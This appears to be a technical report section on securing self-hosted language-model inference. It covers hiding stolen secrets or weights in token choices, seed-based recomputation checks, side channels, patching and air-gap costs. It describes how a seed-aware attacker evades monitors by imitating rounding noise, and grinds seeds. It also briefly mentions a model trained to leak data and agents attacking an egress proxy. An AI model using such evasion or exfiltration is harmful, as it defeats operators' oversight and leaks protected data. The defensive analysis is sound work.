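A compromised host can leak data without a link or other address by hiding it in ordinary prose that displays safely on any device.

The serving software normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely. An attacker who controls the software can leak a secret by choosing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. If the attacker encrypts the secret first, its bits look random, so the choices have the same statistics as normal sampling. A partner who receives the answer and knows the probabilities can recover the bits.

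The amount of data a token can hide depends on its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. Two equally likely tokens give one bit. If one token has a 99% probability and the other 1%, the choice holds only 0.08 bits. Creative writing is less predictable than a copied address or a line of code, and therefore has more room for hidden data.

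At one usable bit per token, a 500-token answer carries 500 bits, or about 62 bytes, which is enough for a 40-byte access key. A page of plain text would take 48 such answers. A two-page summary that an analyst exports from an isolated site might contain 1,300 tokens, enough for four keys.

The theoretical maximum is far higher, at more than 17 bits per token for a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. To reach it, an attacker would have to ignore the model's probabilities, and the answers would be gibberish that a simple filter would catch. A careful attacker's text is much harder for a filter to detect. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof that, if basic cryptography works, some scheme can hide messages from any efficient filter that examines only the text.

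As a simple precaution, an operator can stop the gateway from returning token probabilities. Some serving interfaces return the probabilities of the leading tokens with each answer. The attacks that Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* depend on this information, because the receiver needs to know the probabilities. An attacker could still use a simpler code that works from the text alone, but would send less data.

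### Recomputing answers with the same seed

Unlike an outside filter, the operator can run the same model on the same prompt. The "random" numbers used to choose tokens are computed from a starting value called a seed. If the operator knows the seed, it can work out which token an honest host should have sent.

Rinberg and colleagues turned this into a method of checking answers, published in November 2025:

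1. The gateway records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software, in a log that the inference host cannot alter.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the answers at random. The attacker must not be able to predict which ones.
3. The trusted server runs the prompt and the recorded answer through its own copy of the model. It does this in a single pass, which is faster than writing the answer again, and obtains the model's scores for every position.
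4. At each position, it recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token should have won.
5. It scores how plausible the token actually sent was, allowing for small calculation differences between machines, and flags those that fall below a threshold.

Feeding in the recorded answer also prevents one harmless difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. If the server generated its own answer and produced "large" where the host had produced "big", all the text after that word could differ.

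vLLM chooses tokens with a method called the Gumbel-Max rule:

chosen token = the token i with the largest value of lᵢ / T + gᵢ

where:

- **lᵢ** is the model's raw score for token i, called a logit.
- **T** is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random.
- **gᵢ** is a random number for that token, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The seed fixes its value.

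Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model is choosing between three words:

| Word | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| large | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| vast | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

An honest host sends "large". A different GPU might calculate slightly different logits because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the result. Rounding could swap two words with nearly equal logits, but it could hardly close a gap of 3.7. If the host sent "big", the trusted server could reasonably flag the response as suspicious.

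The score for the token that the host sent is

score = ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Δ is the gap between its total and the winner's, σ is the assumed size of the calculation noise, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The winner scores −0.69. With σ set to 1, as in the test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, "big" scores −5.4. It falls below their threshold of −5, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.5.

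Rinberg and colleagues add a second test for tokens that fall below the threshold. They call a token suspicious if it is among the model's top choices by logit, and dangerous if it is not. "Big" has the highest logit in the example, so it would be only suspicious. The distinction limits how much an attacker can send, because choosing among the top eight tokens conveys at most three bits.

The method works because honest machines given the same seed produce nearly identical output. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, even between different types of GPU. An operator could also use the scoring method to find misconfigured servers. Its companion paper, *DiFR* (2025), reports that 300 tokens are enough to tell almost perfectly whether a server is running a copy of the model compressed to four bits per weight.

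### How much a thief could still send

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's theoretical capacity while wrongly marking fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. At 0.5% of capacity, the theft takes 200 times as long.

Take the large service from the discussion of bandwidth caps, which sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day and runs a one-terabyte model:

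| What the thief can use | Full weights | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The whole output | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| The 0.5% that verification leaves | 200 days | 12.5 days |

Verification and a cap together therefore slow the theft more than either does alone, but compression offsets much of the gain. With 14-fold compression, which experiments on a small model support, the theft would take about 14 days.

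The factor of 200 also overstates the method's benefit, because it compares the remaining capacity with 17 bits per token, a rate that only gibberish could reach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. A thief who already had to write normal-looking prose could send perhaps one bit per token, so the method would slow the theft about tenfold.

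However, 0.5% is an upper limit, and a real attack would probably be slower. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief's partner has an exact copy of the model's probabilities and knows the seed. They also count every token that would pass the check as available to the thief, whether or not anyone could design a code that used them all.

### False alarms and patient attackers

At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, about one in 20 honest answers of 500 tokens would contain a token marked dangerous, because every token is another chance for a false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues left each operator to decide how to combine the per-token results.

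Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, using four open models and simulated sequences of 250 answers. The rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest sequences for every model. It also missed every attack by a host that did not know the seed, because the attacker always chose from the model's leading tokens. Like "big" in the example, those tokens could be suspicious but never dangerous.

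Their alternative looks at whole answers and keeps a running total of the evidence. It first measures how often honest answers contain a wide-gap mismatch, meaning a token that lost by more than a set margin. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it.

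The monitor runs this calculation for seven margins, averages the results, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. On honest traffic, the average is not expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Including the chance that the honest rate was underestimated, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only if the operator takes the first measurements while the host is known to be clean, and only while the mix of prompts, the model and the serving system stay the same.

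The new test caught every simulated attack by a host that did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. But on an ordinary server, the compromised software chooses the tokens itself and so can see the seed. Such an attacker can follow the honest choice almost everywhere and change a token only where two totals are nearly equal, as rounding might. The results at the highest rate tested on each model were much less reassuring:

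| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

Honest runs of the last two models produced more wide-gap mismatches, which made the attacker's mismatches harder to distinguish from normal ones. Both models divide their weights into experts, and small rounding differences may send a token to a different expert, but four models are too few to establish this as the cause. Each model's normal rates were estimated from 125 honest answers, and an operator with far more might be able to set tighter limits.

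At 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day would take roughly three years to leak a terabyte of hidden data. A 40-byte key would leak in about 38 answers of the length used in the test. Verification therefore helps protect large weights, much as a bandwidth cap does, but offers little protection for credentials.

### Making the calculation exact

The attacker in these tests passes off changed tokens as the result of rounding differences. If the trusted server could reproduce every calculation to the last bit, any changed token would prove a fault or an attack.

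*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary software can often reproduce inference results exactly. Repeated runs on vLLM gave identical results when they used the same type of GPU, the same weights and software versions, the same division of work between GPUs, and the same batch size, which is the number of requests a GPU processes together. The batch size changes from moment to moment, so the host has to record it at each step. The other details rarely change while a model is in service.

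The main exceptions were some routines for models stored at low precision, because they add numbers in an unpredictable order. In the tests of mixture-of-experts systems, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave varying results for this reason. Operators of heavily compressed models should test whether the answers are repeatable before relying on exact checks.

The trusted server does not need the same hardware as the inference host. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the calculations of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, and it matched every recorded value in the parts of a small model that he compared. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. An operator checking its own hosts can avoid this limitation by using the same type of GPU in the trusted server.

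Another option is to run software whose results do not depend on the batch size. An early version cut GPU throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version. Exact results remove the differences that arise without tampering, which an attacker could imitate, but the log, the seed and the trusted server are still needed.

### What recomputing answers misses

The check does not catch a model that was trained to leak data, because the trusted copy has the same weights. If someone trained the model to hide customer details in its word choices, the copy would choose the same words. The check also misses prompt injection. In EchoLeak, Copilot itself wrote the image address, so recomputing the answer would have produced the same address. Operators still need to restrict what the model can read and what the client displays.

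The seed also has to come from outside the attacker's control. A host that could choose its own seeds could keep generating honest answers until one had a fingerprint beginning with the ten bits it wanted to send. That would take 1,024 tries on average, and the answer would pass even an exact check. The gateway should choose the seed and limit how often the host can restart an answer.

Random sampling works against weight theft because the thief has to alter many answers. If a fraction p of all answers is altered and the operator checks k answers at random, the chance of checking at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one answer in 1,000 is altered, checking 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance. But an attacker who hides a key in one answer out of a million would have a 99.7% chance of escaping the same check.

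An isolated site exports so little that it could recompute every answer before release, provided that staff export the original wording. If the analyst rewrites the summary, this check no longer works, but rewriting also removes most of what a host could have hidden in its choice of words. For short documents, rewriting may be the more practical defence.

The trusted server also needs protection because it holds another copy of the weights. It only needs to send out a verdict on each answer, so the operator can cap its outbound traffic very tightly.

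### What packet sizes and timing reveal

The method from Rinberg and colleagues does not cover timing, which a compromised host could use to send data. The host might release a token quickly for a 0 and slightly late for a 1. At one bit per token, this would leak as much as the text example above, and recomputing the answer would not detect the leak because the text would be unchanged.

Packet sizes and timing can also reveal information even when the host works as intended. Most chat services stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but usually leaves the length of each piece visible. An internet provider, or someone on the same wireless network, can record packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

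Earlier researchers used token lengths to reconstruct parts of answers. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) identifies the topic of the user's prompt. The researchers trained a classifier on encrypted traffic from many conversations to recognise the pattern of packet sizes and gaps between packets for a chosen topic, such as money laundering. The attack worked whether services sent tokens one at a time or several together.

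The classifier was tested on 28 models from major providers. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic, it found 5 to 20% of the target conversations for many of the models, with no false matches. An observer could not read those conversations, but could pick out people to investigate. A patient asking about a particular disease, or a bank's staff asking about a possible merger, might reveal a secret through the topic alone.

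In tests, adding random padding to each packet, grouping tokens together, and inserting dummy packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft responded to the attack by adding random text of varying length to each piece of the streamed answer.

If the operator is also worried about compromised hosts, the gateway should add this padding. Random text looks the same as encrypted data, so a compromised host that generated its own padding could fill it with encrypted pieces of the weights. Padding also uses up part of any bandwidth cap.

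An air gap protects against this kind of observer only inside the site. If an isolated network sends answers between cities over someone else's cable, a person tapping the cable can still record packet sizes and times, however strong the encryption. Mixed traffic from many users is harder to interpret, and some encryption equipment can send data at a constant rate by filling the gaps with dummy traffic.

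For a small internal service, turning off streaming is simpler. The gateway waits for the complete answer, pads it to one of a few standard sizes, and releases it on a fixed schedule, such as every ten seconds. This hides the timing of individual tokens and leaves a compromised host very little room to signal through delays. Users wait longer for the first word, and an observer can still see that someone asked a question and roughly how long the answer took.

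## What each placement costs to run

Both placements need GPUs, administrators and someone to watch for misuse. A connected site also has to maintain a proxy that attackers may target. An air-gapped site has to bring in every update through a controlled import and check every result before it leaves.

| Item | Allowlisted egress | Air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Fixes can arrive the same day | Fixes wait for the next import |
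| Model updates | Download on release, then test | Download, screen, carry in, then test |
| Monitoring | Outside services can help | Staff on site do all of it |
| Staff | Maintain the proxy and allowlist | Import files, review exports and guard rooms |
| Hardware use | Can rent extra GPUs at busy times | Must own enough for the busiest hour |
| Outside tools | Available through the proxy | Local copies only |

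### How many flaws need fixing

Researchers now find software flaws much faster than they did a year ago. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which supplied the count, says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Microsoft's monthly release for October covered 1,415 flaws, up from an average of about 100 before June, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

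Attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), and attackers were already using only one of the flaws in Microsoft's October release.

The 1.4% is easy to misread because VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly found to be exploited by the number published in the same period, and the two groups are often different flaws (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, deliberately keeps the two counts separate. More organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which inflates the number published but not the number exploited. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, even though the number of newly exploited flaws in that half was 495, up 10% from the previous six months.

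An inference host runs very little of the world's software. A third of those 495 flaws were in systems for managing websites, which a GPU host does not need. Another 28 were in AI products, including gateways and tools for building agents. Intruders who attacked one of these products, LangFlow, collected credentials and tried to move to other machines.

### Patching a connected site

Estimates of how quickly attacks follow disclosure vary. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Garrity gives a median of 80 days between publication and known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. That median includes flaws that were already old when evidence of attacks appeared, which may explain much of the difference. In Garrity's data, attackers were using 23% of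 the flaws on or before the day of publication, so immediate patching would have come too late for those flaws.

Machines at the edge of the network need patching first. Garrity found newly exploited flaws in products from most makers of edge devices, including Cisco, Palo Alto and Fortinet. In the first week of September 2026, sensors tracked by Zero Day Clock recorded attempts to exploit a 2022 flaw in Fortinet software, including FortiProxy, so attackers evidently still expect to find unpatched copies.

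An egress proxy can avoid most of this scanning because it doesn't need to accept connections from the internet. But it processes replies from outside servers, and a compromised host can attack it from inside, as OpenAI's agents did. The log collector also needs to be patched quickly. According to Garrity, attackers exploited security tools, a group that includes Splunk, faster than most other kinds of software.

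US federal rules now set patching deadlines by risk. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer the rest. The deadline depends on whether the machine is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Tenable, a security company, gives examples:

| Deadline | When it applies |
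|---|---|
| 3 days | The machine is open to the internet, and an automated attack could take full control |
| 14 days | Attackers already use the flaw, in most cases |
| 60 days | The machine is not open to the internet, and an automated attack could take partial control |
| Next upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

The order covers civilian agencies, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains, but CISA encourages other organisations to take similar steps.

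A machine that is off the public internet has a longer patching deadline, so a GPU host will often have more time than the gateway in front of it. The egress proxy should not get this extra time, even if it does not count as publicly exposed, because one flaw in it could give an intruder a way out. Three days is a sensible target for patching serious flaws in the proxy.

### Patching an air-gapped site

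An attacker on the internet cannot connect to an air-gapped host, which makes a flaw there much harder to use. The flaw also stays open longer, because the fix has to wait for the next import. On average, the wait is half the time between imports, plus the time it takes to screen, carry and test the update. Suppose those steps take a week and use four days of staff time:

| Imports | Average wait | Longest wait | Staff time per year |
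|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 11 days | 14 days | 208 days |
| Monthly | 22 days | 37 days | 48 days |
| Quarterly | 53 days | 98 days | 16 days |

Larger batches would take longer to test, so infrequent imports would save less time than the table suggests.

If Rapid7's figure is right, even weekly imports would deliver many fixes after attacks had begun, and the site would have to rely on its isolation until they arrived. But many other organisations are also slow to patch. Moody's found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). A disciplined air-gapped site with monthly imports would be about two months faster.

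Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do the same with fixes that an isolated site has not yet imported, then hide the attack in a document or software package.

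Staff at an isolated site should first patch the programs that open files from outside, such as virus scanners, archive tools and document viewers, because these handle an attacker's data even though the attacker cannot connect to them. Flaws that let one user spy on another, like the timing leak in vLLM, also matter behind an air gap. Fixes for flaws that require a connection from the internet can usually wait for the next scheduled import.

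### Which models each site can use

An isolated site can install any open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has released the weights for anyone to download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts these with closed models such as Claude and GPT, which companies offer through an API, a connection to servers that run the model.

Some closed models are available behind an air gap, including Gemini on Google's equipment and Claude in AWS's classified regions. The vendor has to agree to this, because the weights leave the sites it directly controls. The contract has to specify who holds the decryption keys, who may administer the machines and how new versions arrive.

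A connected site can run open weights on its own GPUs and send harder requests to a closed model through the proxy. This gives the site access to the newest public models, but the vendor receives the prompt for each request sent to the closed model, along with any records the application has added to it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding the first public closed model that reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best from a US company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an organisation that rules out Chinese models roughly doubles its lag. The comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

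Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The gap on private benchmarks may be a better guide to unfamiliar work, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

An installed model falls one day further behind each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A site that installed it that day and kept it for six months would end up nine months behind. Updating the model more often reduces this lag, but each update takes more staff time for screening and testing.

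A vendor agreement does not guarantee a newer model. The Claude model that AWS added in 2025 to a region for secret information is older than Claude Fable 5.1, which customers can use on GovCloud. Any isolated site with enough GPUs can install Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Fable 5.1 by Raschka's measure.

For much office work, the capability gap between open and closed models may not matter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. It also reports that the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed model. That figure compares list prices for online services, so it does not show what an organisation would pay to run the model on its own hardware.

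### Monitoring that the vendor no longer does

A company that serves its own model can look for misuse across all its customers. If one account keeps asking for help with hacking, the company can search for other accounts sending similar requests and close them all. It can also fix faults centrally, as Microsoft did with the EchoLeak vulnerability, so customers have nothing to install.

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines loses this protection, with or without an air gap. A connected site can replace some of it by sending logs to an outside security service, at the risk of exposing the prompts in them. An isolated site has to provide everything locally:

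- a log that links each prompt, answer and tool request to a named user
- a filter, often a smaller model, that flags harmful requests and unusually broad searches of records
- reviewers with permission to read the flagged conversations
- a procedure for suspending accounts and reporting serious cases outside the site

Local reviewers see only their own users, so a trick that a large vendor has seen many times may be new to them. The site can import updated filters and examples of recent attacks along with its software fixes.

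The loss is modest for a bank's internal assistant, because the bank knows its employees and can discipline them. It is more serious for a vendor that places closed weights at a customer's site, because the vendor cannot see whether someone is using the model for forbidden work or copying its answers to train a rival model. The vendor could require the customer to run its filters and send regular summaries, but it would have to trust the customer to do so honestly.

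Isolated defenders may also have weaker AI tools than their attackers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the security skills of the best open model with those of the leading closed models. A site that uses an open model to search its software for flaws could miss some that a newer closed model would find.

### What network taps cost

An operator that wants an independent record of its traffic can install network taps, devices that copy data as it passes. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya) estimates that taps at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's upfront cost, and taps on internal traffic about 0.2 to 1.5%.

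Tapping the boundary costs little because the answers that cross it are small. A group of 256 GPUs produces an estimated 385,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 250 bytes to send, most of it packaging around the text, so the group sends 0.77 gigabits a second. A centre with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 such groups and sends about 600 gigabits a second.

To be cautious, nacicankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic. That would take about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each, or $885,000 in total. Colossus 1, an xAI data centre that uses the same type of GPU group, cost about $9.3 billion.

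Inside the centre, GPUs exchange so much data that taps could record only random samples of it. For a centre that cost as much as Colossus 1, these internal taps would cost between $19 million and $140 million. Taps on traffic to and from storage could plausibly record a fingerprint of all of it for 0.3 to 0.5% of the centre's cost, and this record would show when someone loaded or copied a model.

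The boundary figure covers only parts. Because nacicankaya designed the system for governments that want to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, an operator watching its own network could use a simpler design. That operator would still have to pay for installation, storage and people to examine the results.

The percentages would also be much higher at a small site. Suitable tap hardware costs up to $10,000 a unit, about as much as the single GPU that Senges bought to run a whole service.

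If the tap sits in the path of the traffic, its failure would stop the service, so the site also has to pay for reliability. By nacicankaya's estimate, a group of 256 GPUs can earn $100,000 a day, so a spare device would pay for itself in the first outage it prevented. The same reasoning applies to the gateway, but a connected site can usually tolerate a short failure of its egress proxy because the GPU hosts do not need outside connections to answer requests.

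A fully air-gapped site has no internet traffic to tap at its boundary, so it can spend the money it would have spent there on internal taps or on the links between its buildings.

### Staff and hardware

A connected site needs people to maintain the allowlist, update the proxy and investigate refused connections. If the cluster connects to only a few destinations, an existing security team may be able to take on this work.

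An air-gapped site needs more people, partly to review exports. If analysts submit 20 summaries a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take more than three hours. The site also needs its own experts in storage, networks and GPUs, because a supplier's engineers cannot log in remotely to diagnose a fault.

Guarding model weights against a foreign state costs far more. Under the SL5 draft's two-person rule, covering two posts day and night takes 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Thiergart and colleagues also want post-employment restrictions for staff with the most access, which may make these posts harder to fill.

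Isolated GPUs tend to be idle more often than shared ones because other departments and customers cannot use them when demand is low. If an isolated cluster is busy 20% of the time and a shared cluster of the same size and price is busy 60% of the time, each answer from the isolated cluster costs three times as much in hardware. An organisation with two isolated networks may have to buy a cluster for each.

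A connected site can own enough GPUs for normal demand and rent more at busy times, if its rules allow it to send prompts to rented machines. An isolated site can run large jobs on idle GPUs overnight, such as summarising archives or recomputing the day's answers to check for hidden data.

Outside tools add work at both sites. A connected site can let a tool sandbox search the web or query a supplier's database, but someone has to review each new destination. At an isolated site, staff have to import copies of reference works, code libraries and news, then keep them up to date. Live services such as flight booking are unavailable there.

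### When staff work around the system

Heavy isolation may drive people to less secure alternatives. An analyst who finds the approved assistant slow or out of date might retype a confidential paragraph into a chatbot on a personal phone. The text then reaches an outside company without going through a proxy or being logged or reviewed. If this happened often, the organisation would be safer with a monitored connection.

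Claude Code users readily approve permission requests, which offers some indirect support for this argument, but approving a prompt too readily is different from breaking a rule. A better test would compare how often staff use unapproved chatbots before and after their employer isolates its own assistant. Anthropic's trials of isolated environments could also show how strong the temptation is likely to be.

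The objection is much weaker for model weights than for documents. An impatient employee can retype a page as a shortcut but can't retype 810 gigabytes, and copying a model onto a drive is theft.

For documents, the organisation can make the approved system easier to use, with terminals near people's desks, a recent model and quick reviews of exports. It can also give staff a connected assistant for work that involves no confidential records. A ban on phones in the room makes retyping harder, but an employee can still remember a paragraph and type it at home.
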